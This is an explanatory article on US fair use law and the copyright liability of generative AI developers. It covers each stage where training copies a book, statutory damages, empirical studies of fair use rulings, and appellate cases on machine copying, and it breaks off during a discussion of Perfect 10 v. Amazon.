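# Transformative use in the courts and the copyright liability of generative AI models

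## Fair use and the points at which a generative model copies

Copyright in the United States gives authors exclusive rights over their original works for a limited time. Fair use is the main general exception, and it allows some copying without permission or payment. Judges have applied it to book reviews, biographies, parodies and search engines, and since 2025 to the training of AI models. Developers train generative models, the systems behind chatbots and image generators, on enormous collections of books, articles, pictures and music, much of it under copyright and unlicensed. When the copyright owners sue, the developers' main defence is fair use, which often depends on whether the copying was "transformative".

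### What copyright covers

Copyright protects expression, such as the words of a novel or the lines of a drawing. It leaves facts, ideas, methods and systems free for anyone to use, however much work it took to find them. A historian who spends ten years establishing when a ship sank can stop others from copying her chapters, but anyone may repeat the date.

A copyright owner has the exclusive right to reproduce the work, distribute copies to the public and prepare derivative works, which are adaptations such as translations, abridgements and film versions. The owner also controls public performance and display, which come up less often with AI. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (U.S. Copyright Office, 2025) explains that to establish infringement, an owner must prove a valid copyright and show that the defendant copied original elements of the work. A copy with significant changes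 still infringes if it remains substantially similar to the protected parts.

Copyright protects expression but not ideas, which makes it difficult to apply to AI training. Meta told the Copyright Office that training serves to identify language patterns across a broad body of content, and nobody owns such patterns. But a developer first has to copy whole books to find them, which clearly falls within the reproduction right, so the developer needs a licence or a defence.

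### The four factors

Judges developed fair use case by case for more than a century before Congress wrote it into the Copyright Act of 1976, where it stands in the U.S. Code's *§ 107. Limitations on exclusive rights*. The section opens with examples of purposes that may qualify, among them criticism, news reporting, teaching and research. Then come four factors that a court has to consider:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or serves nonprofit education.
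2. The nature of the copyrighted work. Novels and songs generally get stronger protection than factual or functional writing.
3. The amount and importance of what the defendant took, in relation to the whole work.
4. The effect of the use on the market for the work or on its value. The main concern here is substitution, where people take the copy, or a product built from it, in place of the original.

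Congress did not assign weights to the fair use factors or say what to do when they conflict, so two careful judges can reach different results even when they agree on every fact of a case.

### How "transformative" entered the law

Pierre Leval was a federal trial judge in New York when the court of appeals above him disagreed with two of his fair use decisions. In *Toward a Fair Use Standard*, Leval (1990) concluded that neither his rulings nor those of other judges had followed a consistent theory. He proposed asking what justifies the copying. He argued that the answer depends mainly on whether the use is transformative, meaning that it is productive and employs the borrowed material "in a different manner or for a different purpose from the original". Republishing a passage in new packaging fails that test. He thought the doctrine exists to protect uses that treat the passage as raw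 material for new information, new aesthetics or new insights.

Leval cautioned that a transformative aim does not guarantee a finding of fair use, and that a critic who quotes far more than the criticism requires may still lose. He also wanted courts to examine each borrowed passage separately, a lesson he drew from his own mistake in a suit over a biography of J. D. Salinger. He had excused the quotations largely because the book as a whole was instructive, and had overlooked that the biographer took some of them because they made good reading.

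Four years later the Supreme Court adopted Leval's term in a dispute over a parody of Roy Orbison's 1964 ballad "Oh, Pretty Woman". The rap group 2 Live Crew wrote the parody in 1989, and their manager offered the publisher, Acuff-Rose, credit and a fee. Acuff-Rose refused, the group released the song anyway, and nearly a quarter of a million copies had sold by the time the publisher sued. A trial court found fair use, but the court of appeals reversed, mainly because the parody was commercial. It presumed that every commercial use was unfair, and it presumed harm to the market for the same reason.

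In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music, Inc.* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected both presumptions. Justice David Souter wrote that courts applying the first factor must consider whether the new work merely supersedes the original or "adds something new, with a further purpose or different character". The more transformative the work, the less its commercial nature counts against it.

Two reasons support that trade-off. First, copyright exists to promote science and the arts, and transformative works generally advance that goal, whether or not somebody earns money from them. Second, commerciality matters partly because it suggests that the copier is taking the owner's customers. That inference makes sense for someone who sells plain duplicates, but it weakens as the new work moves away from the old one, because a parody and a love ballad usually serve different audiences. A savage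 parody may destroy demand for the original, but the law counts lost demand as harm only when the new work substitutes for the old one.

The Court used similar reasoning to distinguish parody from satire. A parodist has to imitate a song to comment on it, but a satirist who borrows the same song to mock society at large could have used other material or written something new, and so needs a further justification for borrowing. Courts have applied the *Campbell* formula ever since, though the Supreme Court read it more narrowly in *Warhol* (2023).

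### Burden of proof, summary judgment and precedent

The Supreme Court sent 2 Live Crew's case back to the lower courts instead of finding fair use outright, in part because neither side had offered evidence on whether the parody hurt the market for a non-parody rap version of Orbison's song. The missing evidence counted against the group because fair use is an affirmative defence, which the defendant must prove. An AI developer who relies on fair use has the same burden of proof, although in practice both sides bring evidence about the market.

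The trial court had ruled for 2 Live Crew on summary judgment, which lets a judge decide a case without a trial when no material fact is in real dispute. The procedure suits many fair use cases because the parties often agree on what the defendant copied and argue only about its legal significance. It did not suit this case because the missing evidence concerned a material fact.

*Campbell* went through all three levels of the federal courts. Copyright suits begin in a district court, before a single judge. The losing side can appeal to the court of appeals for the region, or circuit, and can then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, though the Court seldom agrees. Every court must follow the Supreme Court. A district judge must also follow the court of appeals for her own circuit, but not the others, so the Ninth Circuit's reading of section 107 controls in California and the Second Circuit's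 controls in New York. A district judge's ruling sets no binding precedent, so another judge in the same district may decide a similar case differently.

### One book, from download to output

Suppose an author published a novel in 2015 and has not licensed it to any AI company. Developers want such books because edited, varied prose makes good training material.

The first copying happens when the developer acquires the text. The developer might scrape it from a website, download it from a shadow library (an online collection of pirated books), or use a dataset that somebody else assembled. The Pile, which developers have used to train a number of language models, included Books3, a set of 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source. Downloading makes a copy wherever the file comes from, and the developer that downloads it may be infringing copyright. Whoever assembled the dataset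 and put it online also made and distributed copies.

Storing and cleaning the data creates more copies. Engineers move the novel between storage systems, convert its format and sort it into filtered subsets. They strip out text with little training value, sometimes including the lines that name the author or copyright owner, and removing those lines may breach a separate provision, section 1202. Some compilers deliberately sample favoured sources more than once, and the finished Pile contains duplicates of documents from Books3. Each of these files is a further reproduction by the developer or the compiler, and deleting it afterwards does not undo the infringement. Abridging or rewriting the text may also involve the right to make derivative works.

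Next, software converts the text into tokens, which are numbers that stand for words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A program can turn these numbers back into the words, so the tokenised novel is best understood as another copy in a different format, also made by the developer.

To train a model, the developer copies the dataset onto fast storage and feeds it to the model in batches. The Copyright Office illustrates the process with a line from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". The model assigns a probability to each token that might follow "There are few". Software compares this prediction with the actual next word, "people", and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make "people" more likely after those words. The process repeats for every token in the passage, then for other passages.

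The copy on fast storage is plainly a reproduction. It is less certain whether the batches that pass through memory are copies, because the law counts something as a copy only if it lasts for "more than transitory duration". One appeals court held that data did not last long enough in a buffer that stored each piece of a television programme for no more than 1.2 seconds. Whether a training batch lasts long enough depends on the hardware and software, but this may matter little because the developer has already made many durable copies.

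Whether the model's weights also contain a copy of the novel is contested, and depends on memorisation, which means retaining training text closely enough to reproduce it. If they do contain a copy, anyone who copies the weights could be infringing, not just the developer that trained the model. A phone maker copies them when it installs the model on its devices, and a start-up copies them when it downloads the model to build its own product. In 2025 one version of Meta's openly released Llama 3 was being downloaded more than six million times a month.

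The last point at which copying can occur is the output. If a chatbot prints two pages of the novel, that is probably a reproduction, and either the company running the system or the user who typed the prompt might count as the infringer. The Copyright Office left that question to a later part of its study. If the chatbot adapts the novel's protected expression into a new chapter, the result may be an unauthorised derivative work. The company that deploys a model usually wraps it in other software, which may include an output filter that blocks text matching protected works, or a search tool that fetches articles from the web and adds them to the user's prompt. Fetching an article makes a copy separate from any made in training.

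The U.S. Copyright Office believes that fair use must be considered separately for the different uses in this chain. A court could find that the training was fair use but the download that preceded it was not, or that both were fair use but a particular output infringes.

### Direct and secondary liability

Direct liability falls on whoever commits the infringing act. The copyright owner does not have to show that the infringer meant to infringe or knew about the copyright. If downloading, cleaning or training infringes, the developer is clearly the direct infringer, because its own staff and machines do the copying.

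Secondary liability makes one party answer for an infringement that someone else commits. Its two main forms are vicarious and contributory liability. Vicarious liability applies to a party that has the right and ability to control the infringer and profits directly from the infringement. Contributory liability applies to a party that helps bring the infringement about. The Supreme Court narrowed contributory liability on March 25, 2026, in a suit by Sony and other music companies against Cox, an internet provider whose subscribers had shared pirated songs. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, the Court held that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it induced the infringement or provided a service tailored for it, and that Cox had done neither. Courts had previously asked whether a defendant knew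 of the infringement and materially contributed to it. In *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, the law professor Tyler Ochoa (2026) reads the majority opinion, which seven justices joined, as seemingly rejecting that standard.

For AI companies, the change mainly affects liability for outputs. If a court decides that the user, not the company, makes the copy when a chatbot reproduces the novel on request, the novelist must rely on secondary liability to sue the company. Proof that the company knew its users were doing this would probably no longer be enough for a contributory claim. The novelist would also struggle to show that a general-purpose chatbot is a service tailored for infringement, because it has many lawful uses, as internet access does. The change does not reduce a developer's liability for copies it made itself.

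### What an infringer pays

A copyright owner who wins can claim actual losses plus the infringer's related profits. Losses are often hard to prove, and the owner may instead choose statutory damages at any time before final judgment. The U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights § 504* (2024) sets these at $750 to $30,000 for each work, "as the court considers just". A version of the Code checked on August 26, 2026 had the same figures. The court may award up to $150,000 if the owner proves that the infringement was wilful, which broadly means that the infringer knew it was infringing or recklessly disregarded the risk. Sprigman (2022) notes that an award can drop to $200 if the infringer had no reason to think the conduct unlawful. According to the Copyright Alliance, a rightsholders' group, a proper copyright notice on the work prevents that reduction. Courts have little guidance on choosing an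 amount within these limits, and Samuelson and Wheatland document awards that they consider arbitrary, inconsistent and excessive.

Under section 412 of the Copyright Act, quoted in the case digest Internet Library, an owner can get neither statutory damages nor attorney's fees if the infringement of a published work began before the work was registered with the Copyright Office, unless the owner registered it within three months of first publication. An author who has not registered can still do so and sue, but only for actual losses and the infringer's profits, which may be very small for one novel among hundreds of thousands.

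Because the award is made per work, copying the same novel at five stages of development still produces one award against the developer. The total depends on the number of different works infringed. If a single developer infringed all 196,640 books in Books3, and each was a separate work with a timely registration, the minimum would be about $147 million. The ordinary maximum would be about $5.9 billion, and the maximum for wilful infringement about $29.5 billion.

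## What statistical studies of fair use rulings show

Section 107 assigns no weights to its four factors, so legal scholars have tried to infer the weights from judges' rulings. They collect the written opinions that apply the test, record how the judge ruled on each factor, and count the results. In these studies, defendants who plead fair use win about four times in ten, and those whose use the judge calls transformative win more than nine times in ten. Neither figure is the probability that an AI developer will win its case.

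### How often defendants win

The largest count is in *An Empirical Study of U.S. Copyright Fair Use Opinions Updated, 1978-2019* (2020), by Barton Beebe, a law professor at New York University. It covers 579 federal opinions from 435 cases, starting in the year the current Copyright Act took effect. District courts wrote 433 of the opinions, appeals courts 139 and the Supreme Court seven. For each factor, Beebe recorded whether the judge thought it favoured fair use, disfavoured it, was neutral or raised an unresolved question of fact. Judges apply the test mechanically, which reduces the guesswork in classifying their views. They went through all four factors in 87.5% of the opinions, and since 2006 more than three quarters of opinions have stated explicitly which side each factor favours.

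Judges found fair use in 40.2% of the opinions and rejected it in 44.9%. They left the question open or split their ruling in the rest. Some disputes produced as many as five opinions as they moved between lower and higher courts, so Beebe did a second count using only the last opinion in each case. Defendants won 38.2% of the time in that count.

The rate varies a great deal with the stage at which the judge ruled. Beebe's figures for final opinions include these:

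| How the question reached the judge | Final opinions | Found fair use | Rejected fair use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a preliminary injunction | 57 | 38.2% | 61.8% |
| Summary judgment, only the owner asked | 61 | – | 80.3% |
| Summary judgment, only the defendant asked | 85 | 69.4% | – |
| Summary judgment, both sides asked | 120 | 42.5% | 44.2% |
| Trial before a judge without a jury | 47 | 25.5% | 74.5% |

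A preliminary injunction stops the disputed use while the case continues. The dashes appear because a judge who denies one side's request for summary judgment sends the question to trial rather than ruling for the other side. Lawyers tend to ask for summary judgment when they expect to get it, so the 69.4% does not show that the procedure favors defendants, and owners who ask alone do even better. Results are nearly even in the row where both sides asked, which avoids most of that distortion. *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, the two 2025 rulings on training language models, both came at summary judgment.

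Hopeless defences lower defendants' average win rate. Pleading fair use costs a defendant very little, and a conscientious judge will work through the four factors even when the claim is absurd. Beebe tried to screen out such cases by length, assuming that judges spend few words on frivolous arguments. Defendants won 36.8% of the injunction and bench-trial opinions that gave at least a tenth of their words to fair use, and 45.0% of those that gave it at least 40%. The screen is imperfect because judges usually need more words to accept the defence than to reject it, so excluding short opinions removes losses for reasons unrelated to their merit.

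Scholars disagree about whether defendants have been winning more often over time. Netanel (2011), in *Making Sense of Fair Use*, reported that their win rate rose dramatically as courts embraced the transformative use doctrine. Beebe, with nine more years of opinions, found that the win rate was flat across all opinions but rose somewhat after 2000 when he counted only final opinions that settled the fair use question.

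Beebe's figures do not support fair use's reputation for lawlessness, at least by comparison with other civil litigation. The law professor Lawrence Lessig described fair use as merely "the right to hire a lawyer". In Beebe's data, appeals courts reversed the trial judge in 31.3% of their majority opinions, and 11.3% drew a dissent, both ordinary rates. A judge's politics had no detectable relation to the result. Among final opinions, courts in the Second Circuit found fair use 41.9% of the time and other courts 36.5%, a gap that chance could easily produce.

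### What follows a finding of transformative use

Beebe compared findings on transformativeness with fair use outcomes in 246 opinions from *Campbell* in 1994 through 2019, excluding dissents, concurrences, reversed opinions and those that left fair use undecided. Judges called the use transformative in 78 opinions and found fair use in 75 of those. They called it non-transformative in 101 and rejected fair use in 95 of those. Another 55 opinions did not address transformativeness, and defendants won 32 of them.

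A defendant whose use is found transformative almost always wins, but many defendants win without that finding. Of the 118 opinions that upheld fair use, 43 contained no clear finding of transformativeness, and in 19 of those the defendant had copied the whole work. The three defendants who lost despite the finding were a service that recorded television broadcasts for searching, the publisher of a *Harry Potter* reference guide, and the publisher of a *Seinfeld* quiz book. In each case the judge qualified the finding, for instance by calling the television service "at least somewhat transformative".

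Liu (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Transformative Use in Copyright Law*, coded all 260 reported decisions on transformative use through January 1, 2017, on 83 variables. Of the decisions that upheld transformative use and resolved the case, 94% found fair use. Courts also tended to let a finding of transformative use override every other consideration, including commercial purpose, bad faith, copying of nearly the whole work, and evidence of market harm even where a working licence market existed.

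Courts have found a use transformative when the defendant physically altered the work, when the defendant only gave it a new purpose, and when the defendant did neither. Liu therefore does not conclude that the law has become predictable. In Liu's view, judges welcome the term "transformative" because its ambiguity lets them follow their intuitions while appearing to follow precedent.

Netanel examined 79 opinions from 68 cases over a shorter period, 2006 to 2010. Judges unequivocally called the use transformative in 22 of the opinions and found fair use in 20 of those. The other two outcomes were mainly procedural. An appeals court declined to overturn a jury's verdict against the defendant, and a district judge declined to dismiss a suit before seeing any evidence of market harm.

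Asay, Sloan and Sobczak (2020), in *Is Transformative Use Eating the World?*, began with 1,017 search results from 1991 to 2017 and kept 441 opinions from 416 cases. They dropped opinions that discussed fewer than two fair use factors and those in which the judge left fair use for trial. The share of trial court fair use opinions that used the concept of transformative use rose to about 91% after 2011. Defendants won about as often in opinions that discussed transformativeness as in opinions that did not. About half of the defendants who argued that their use was transformative won that point, and whichever side won it nearly always won the case.

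The studies behind Beebe's 96%, Liu's 94% and Netanel's 91% counted many of the same opinions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent results would be. They also coded opinions differently. Netanel counted a judge as applying the doctrine if the judge asked the *Campbell* question in any words, while Beebe looked for the word "transformative". Under Netanel's definition, 87% of opinions from 2006 to 2010 applied the doctrine. Requiring the word lowers the share to about 72% of the same opinions.

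### A worked example with 100 cases

In an invented example with numbers close to the real ones, 100 defendants plead fair use and get a ruling. Judges call 35 of the uses transformative, and 33 of those defendants (94%) win. Of the other 65, seven win.

| | Wins | Loses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge calls the use transformative | 33 | 2 | 35 |
| Judge does not | 7 | 58 | 65 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

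Defendants won 40% of cases overall, which is consistent with their 94% win rate when judges called the use transformative. The overall rate also depends on how often judges call a use transformative and how often defendants win when they don't. If judges had called 50 of 100 uses transformative, 47 of those defendants would have won at the same 94% rate, and three wins among the other 50 would bring the overall rate to 50%.

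A company that has just received a complaint does not know whether a judge will call its use transformative, so 94% is not its chance of winning. Its chance depends mainly on how many uses judges call transformative, and a change in the legal definition can alter that number sharply. Suppose that after *Warhol* narrowed the test in 2023, judges called only 20 of the 100 uses transformative, and the win rates for transformative and non-transformative uses stayed the same. About 27 defendants would win instead of 40, but the win rate among transformative uses would still be 94%.

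The table also does not show why the winners won. Judges may decide first whether a use is transformative and let that answer decide the rest of the case. Or they may be persuaded on some other ground, such as that the copying cost the owner nothing, and call the use transformative only when writing the opinion. Both explanations would produce the same table. It is also possible that the facts determine both rulings. A critic who quotes two lines of a poem to attack it has a new purpose and takes no sales from the poet, and a court would probably excuse her even if Leval had never coined the term "transformative use".

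Beebe estimated that a transformative finding multiplies the odds of fair use by 86 to 91, controlling for whether the use was commercial, whether the original was creative, and several other factors. In one version of the model, the finding raises the predicted chance of fair use from 42% to 99%. But most of those controls are also findings by the same judge in the same opinion. If the judge shaped the opinion to fit a conclusion, the controls carry the same bias as the transformative finding, so the regression cannot show whether that finding drove the outcome.

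Matthew Sag tried to avoid this problem in *Predicting Fair Use* (2012), which analysed district court cases from 1978 to early 2011. He coded facts that the parties could have known before going to court, rather than what judges said about the factors. According to Netanel's account of an earlier draft, Sag suspected that lower courts first decide whether a use is fair and then call the uses they favour transformative. Defendants did better when they used a creative work for an informational purpose or the reverse, which Sag called a creativity shift, and when they copied only part of the work. They did worse when they put the work into a commercial product without adding any labour or creativity. *Reliable Sources?* (Travis, 2026) puts the average win rate in Sag's sample at almost exactly 40%.

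Sag's results make it harder to believe that judges decide at random and add reasons later, since facts that ought to matter predicted the outcome. The results are also consistent with judges following the doctrine. Netanel points out that the doctrine tells judges to favour uses that involve a creativity shift, so a judge who applied it faithfully would produce the same correlation.

### Whether purpose or market harm decides the case

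Scholars disagree about which fair use factor most influences rulings. Beebe thinks it is still factor four, market effect, while Netanel, Liu, and Asay and colleagues think it is transformativeness, which is part of factor one. The disagreement matters for AI because a developer may have a strong argument about the purpose of its use and a weak one about market effect.

In the 579 opinions Beebe studied, the ruling on factor four had a correlation of 0.853 with the overall result, where 1 would mean that the two always moved together. The correlation was 0.804 for factor one, 0.706 for the amount taken, and 0.350 for the nature of the work. Judges reached the same result on factors one and four in 72.5% of opinions, so it is hard to tell which of the two had more influence on the overall result.

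The informative cases are those in which factors one and four conflict, and Beebe found only 44. The outcome followed factor four in half of them and factor one in 36%, or about 22 cases to 16. In the rest, the judge left fair use unresolved. A fair coin tossed 38 times would split at least that unevenly about four times in ten, so the result is very weak evidence that factor four matters most, as Beebe more or less concedes.

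Another reason to discount the 0.853 is that judges usually reach factor four last and, as Beebe observes, treat it as a "metafactor" that pulls together what they have said about the other three. He got nearly the same results when he tested which findings predicted the factor four ruling as when he tested which predicted the verdict. A ruling that partly summarises the verdict will naturally correlate with it. Sag similarly criticised the near-perfect match between factor four and the outcome in earlier studies as "a statistic so impressive that it engenders disbelief".

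Netanel bases his case for transformativeness on history. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court called market effect the most important factor. *Campbell* abandoned that ranking nine years later, but Netanel argues that the lower courts did not fully follow until after 2005. If he is right, a sample that starts in 1978 mixes two bodies of law. Beebe answers that his correlations have not changed much over the decades, although judges now write more about factor one and less about factor four.

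Beebe also tested whether judges make all four factors match the result, which he calls stampeding. For each opinion, he subtracted the number of factors the judge counted against fair use from the number counted in favour, so an opinion with all four in favour would score four. The 78 opinions that found a transformative use averaged 1.99, so judges were acknowledging that some factors weighed against fair use.

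Asay and colleagues think this measure misses how judges treat the factors they concede. A judge may admit that the original was highly creative, which counts against the defendant, but add that this carries little weight because the use was transformative. Beebe's measure would treat that judge as weighing the factors independently, even though the conceded factor did not affect the ruling. Asay and colleagues tracked such cross-references and found that transformativeness influenced how judges handled other factors more often than any other consideration did. This seems to be the better account of the reasoning in written opinions. It still covers only written reasoning, and a judge who had privately decided the case on market harm could write the same sentences.

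For AI cases, one count in Beebe's article may be more useful than any of the correlations. Of the 78 opinions that found a transformative use, only six also held that market effect weighed against the defendant. The only three defendants who lost were among those six. Over a quarter of a century, then, judges rarely found both a transformative use and market harm, and when they did, the finding of transformative use helped the defendant much less.

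### Disputes that never reach an opinion

All these studies count written opinions, and most copyright disputes end without one. Netanel notes that only a small fraction of potential disputes lead to lawsuits, and that only a small proportion of those lawsuits reach a reported ruling before the parties settle. The cases that do reach a ruling tend to be those with uncertain outcomes, because the owner has little reason to sue when both sides expect the defendant to win, and both have good reason to agree on a payment when they expect the defendant to lose.

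The selection of disputes for litigation can push the win rate towards one half, however broad or narrow the law is. Suppose the law excused nine out of ten unlicensed uses, and everyone knew which ones. Owners would sue only over the doubtful uses, and defendants might win half of those cases. A scholar who read the opinions would find a 50% win rate and could not tell from it that the law excused 90% of uses. A stricter rule need not lower the rate either, because defendants whose cases it weakens may pay to settle, leaving judges with a new set of close cases.

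Outside the courts, practice is sometimes stricter and sometimes looser than the opinions. Netanel describes film-makers, publishers and their insurers who buy licences for uses that a court would probably excuse. He also points to the millions of people who remix and share works online without being sued, though many of them might lose in court.

Which AI cases reach judgment will depend on the financial stakes as much as on the merits. A developer facing billions of dollars in statutory damages might sensibly pay to settle a case it had a 70% chance of winning, while an author with one unregistered novel may not find a suit worth bringing.

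The subject matter of written opinions has also changed. Photographs were at issue in 18 of the 25 district court opinions from 2018 and 14 of the 27 from 2019, and one law firm represented the copyright owner in seven of those 32. In a typical photograph suit, a website has posted one picture without paying for it. Training a model on millions of works raises different questions, so a win rate from these years is a poor basis for predicting how a developer's case will turn out.

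### Citation counts from 2010 to 2024

The studies by Beebe, Liu, Netanel, Sag and Asay and colleagues all stop before *Warhol*. Hannibal Travis, a law professor at Florida International University, covers cases through 2024 but counts something different. Lawyers at Westlaw, a legal research service, summarise each point of law in an opinion and file it under a code called a Key Number. Travis chose six of these codes and counted how often they appeared in 550 cases, half of them from 2017 to 2024. He labels the earlier period 2009 to 2016, though the cases he kept begin in April 2010.

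Travis classed three of the codes as adverse to fair use and three as favourable. Citations of the adverse codes rose 46%, from 133 to 194, while citations of the favourable codes rose 36%, from 70 to 95. He concludes that fair use is in decline.

The counts offer little support for that conclusion. Adverse codes made up 65.5% of the citations in the earlier period and 67.1% in the later one, and a shift of that size could easily be chance. Travis says he did not aim for statistical significance. Half of the increase in adverse citations comes from a single code, which grew from 26 citations to 57 and merely states how a court should assess market harm. A judge may recite that standard and then rule for either side. Without that code, adverse citations rose 28%, more slowly than favourable ones. The favourable group has a similar problem. Nearly all its citations belong to the general code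 for transformative use, a subject a judge can discuss at length before deciding that the use was not transformative.

Travis's explanation is that alarm about "fake news" after the Brexit referendum and the election of Donald Trump in 2016 made courts more protective of established media companies and their licensing income. Even a clear change after 2016 would not prove this, because comparing two periods cannot separate the effect of one event from the effects of others. The later period also includes the surge in photograph suits and two Supreme Court rulings on fair use. Travis lists legal and economic events among the alternative explanations that other researchers might test. Beebe found no link between judges' politics and their fair use rulings, but this neither supports nor refutes Travis's theory, which concerns a mood shared among elites.

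The study also provides little evidence about *Warhol*, which came out in May 2023 and, by Travis's count, accounts for only about 22 citations in the whole sample.

### What the counts can predict for AI cases

Some of the older results bear on arguments that AI developers and copyright owners now make. Training usually involves copying entire works for a commercial product. Among the opinions in Beebe's study that decided whether a use was fair, defendants won 41.2% of the time when they had copied the whole work and 36.9% when the use was commercial. More than 84% of opinions did not address bad faith, which owners may allege when a developer has used a shadow library. Bad faith had no clear effect on the result once Beebe controlled for other findings, but only 20 opinions found it, so the estimate is rough.

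These samples include few cases that closely resemble AI training. Netanel found five opinions from 2006 to 2010 about what he calls digital information location tools. Three concerned Google's search engine, and two concerned a service that checks student papers for plagiarism. All five found the main use transformative, but they came from three lawsuits, and none of the tools produced anything that could compete with the works it had copied.

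Sag's factual patterns are hard to apply to AI training. Developers add a great deal of their own labour, so training falls outside the category that did worst. Whether training is a creativity shift depends on how one describes it. Developers treat a novel as data about language, which sounds informational, but the finished model can also write fiction.

A few AI rulings cannot reveal the underlying odds either. If developers had a 40% chance of winning each case, they would still win at least three of the first four about 18% of the time. If their chance were 60%, they would win no more than two slightly more than half the time. Both calculations treat the cases as independent, which they are not, because judges read one another's opinions, the same companies appear repeatedly, and the evidence on market harm improves as lawyers learn what an earlier judge found missing.

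The rates for appeals are somewhat more useful. If AI cases follow the historical pattern, appeals courts will reverse a little less than a third of the trial court rulings they review. In fair use cases, judges outside the Second and Ninth Circuits also cite those two courts far more often than other appeals courts. Beebe calculated that fair use opinions from outside the Second Circuit cite an average of 1.51 Second Circuit appellate opinions, and that those from outside the Ninth Circuit cite an average of 0.92 Ninth Circuit appellate opinions. A ruling on AI training from New York or California would probably influence judges who are not bound by it.

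## Appeals court rulings on copying by machines, 1992 to 2021

AI developers usually defend training by citing rulings on machines that copied entire works without anyone reading the copies through, rather than rulings on parodies or book reviews. The machines included reverse-engineering tools, image search engines, a plagiarism checker and a searchable library. Most of these defendants won, although copying a whole work normally counts against fair use. In each case, the judges also relied on something that kept the copy from replacing the original, such as the limits on what the service would show in *Google Books*, the ruling that developers cite most.

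### Copying software to reach its unprotected parts

Accolade, an independent game developer, wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console. It considered taking a licence but decided against it because Sega would have insisted on manufacturing all of Accolade's games. Instead, Accolade's engineers bought a Genesis and three Sega cartridges. They used a decompiler to turn the machine code into text that programmers can read, and studied what the three games had in common. From this they wrote a manual on how a game has to communicate with the console, and Accolade built its own games from the manual. Those games contained at least 500,000 bytes each, and the only Sega code in them was a file of 20 to 25 bytes that the newest consoles required before they would run a cartridge.

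In *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade, Inc.* (1992), Judge Stephen Reinhardt wrote for the Ninth Circuit that Accolade's decompiled files and printouts were copies, and that such intermediate copying can infringe even if the finished product contains nothing protected. This part of the ruling hurts AI developers, because they cannot escape liability for their training copies just by showing that the model's outputs do not infringe.

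Accolade's copying was still fair use. Its direct purpose was to study the requirements for compatibility, which copyright doesn't protect because they are functional. Nobody could learn them from a chip without copying the code. Reinhardt reasoned that if decompiling were always unfair, Sega would gain the kind of monopoly over functional features that only a patent can provide. Accolade had copied entire programs, but that carried very little weight because its ultimate use was so limited.

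The two companies' games competed, and Reinhardt accepted that Sega might lose some money. But he distinguished a use that usurps the market for the original from one that merely "enables the copier to enter the market for works of the same type". He reasoned that a sports fan might well buy both Accolade's football game and Sega's.

The holding applies only when the copier has a legitimate reason for wanting the unprotected elements and copying is the only way to reach them. An engineer who can see how a program works by watching the screen probably does not need to copy its code. The court also left Sega free to sue over the finished games.

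Eight years later the Ninth Circuit applied the same reasoning to a more direct competitor. Connectix sold the Virtual Game Station, software that let people play PlayStation games on a Macintosh without buying Sony's console. To build it, its engineers copied the console's built-in operating software, the BIOS, from a chip and ran it on their own computers to watch how it behaved. They copied it again each time they started those computers, and decompiled parts of it when watching was not enough. The finished product contained none of Sony's code.

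In *Sony Computer Entertainment v. Connectix Corporation* (2000), Judge William Canby called Connectix's product "modestly transformative" because it created a new platform for the games and its code was entirely new. He acknowledged that Sony might lose console sales, but he considered Connectix a legitimate competitor and said copyright gave Sony no monopoly over devices that play its games. Sony also argued that Connectix could have made fewer copies. Canby answered that only the method, and not each use of it, had to be necessary, since a rule limiting the number of copies would push engineers towards inefficient solutions.

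Two smaller points in the opinion matter for AI. The trial judge had thought that *Sega* protected studying a program but not using it to develop a product, and Canby rejected the distinction as artificial. One engineer had also downloaded a copy of the BIOS from the internet. Canby did not decide whether that was infringement, but he thought the download had played little or no part in the product, so damages would be an adequate remedy and the court did not need to block sales. A developer that trained on millions of pirated books would find it harder to argue that its downloads played so small a part.

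*Google v. Oracle* (2021), which the Supreme Court decided by six votes to two, belongs only loosely to this group. Google copied about 11,500 lines of "declaring code" from Oracle's Java platform into Android, its phone software. These lines name and organise ready-made tasks that programmers can call on, and Google wrote its own code to carry out the tasks. The copied lines were 0.4% of the Java interface at issue, and they remained in the finished product. The Court assumed that copyright protected them and still found fair use. It reasoned that Google had taken only what it needed to let programmers who already knew Java apply their skills to smartphones. Justice Stephen Breyer stressed that declaring code is further from the core of copyright than most computer programs are. A novel is much closer to that core, so the ruling helps AI developers mainly by confirming that a commercial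 rival can make a transformative use.

### Thumbnails and term papers

Search engines copy works to help people find them. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft Corp.* (2003), the Ninth Circuit held that a search engine's thumbnails of a photographer's pictures were fair use. Arriba Soft's software downloaded full-sized images from other websites, made small, low-resolution thumbnails to display as search results, and deleted the full-sized copies. Leslie Kelly, a photographer of the American West, sued after finding 35 of his pictures in the database.

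Judge Thomas Nelson first explained the court's reasoning in a 2002 opinion, also called *Kelly v. Arriba Soft Corp.* Kelly made his photographs to be looked at. Arriba added nothing to them, but it used them for a different function, indexing the web. Its thumbnails were poor substitutes for the originals because their low resolution made them blur when enlarged, so anyone who wanted a good image still had to visit Kelly's site. Nelson contrasted Arriba's use with a service that relayed radio broadcasts over the telephone so that advertisers could check their commercials. That purpose was also new, but subscribers could still listen for pleasure, and the service had lost its case.

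The 2002 opinion also held that Arriba infringed by displaying Kelly's full-size pictures inside its own pages. The court later withdrew that opinion because the parties had not properly raised the issue, according to the Congressional Research Service. The 2003 ruling therefore protects the thumbnails and leaves the full-size display undecided.

Perfect 10 sold subscribers photographs of nude models, which other websites reposted without permission. Google's image search indexed those sites and stored thumbnails of the pictures. Perfect 10 had also licensed a company to sell reduced-size images for mobile phones, so there was a market for pictures about as small as Google's. In *Perfect 10, Inc. v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2007), Judge Sandra Ikuta held that Google displayed the thumbnails, because its own computers stored and sent them, but not the full-size pictures, because users' browsers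 fetched those from other sites. She held that the thumbnails were fair use because a search engine turns an image into "a pointer directing a user to a source of information". The court considered the harm to phone sales hypothetical because nobody had shown that Google's users were downloading thumbnails to their phones.

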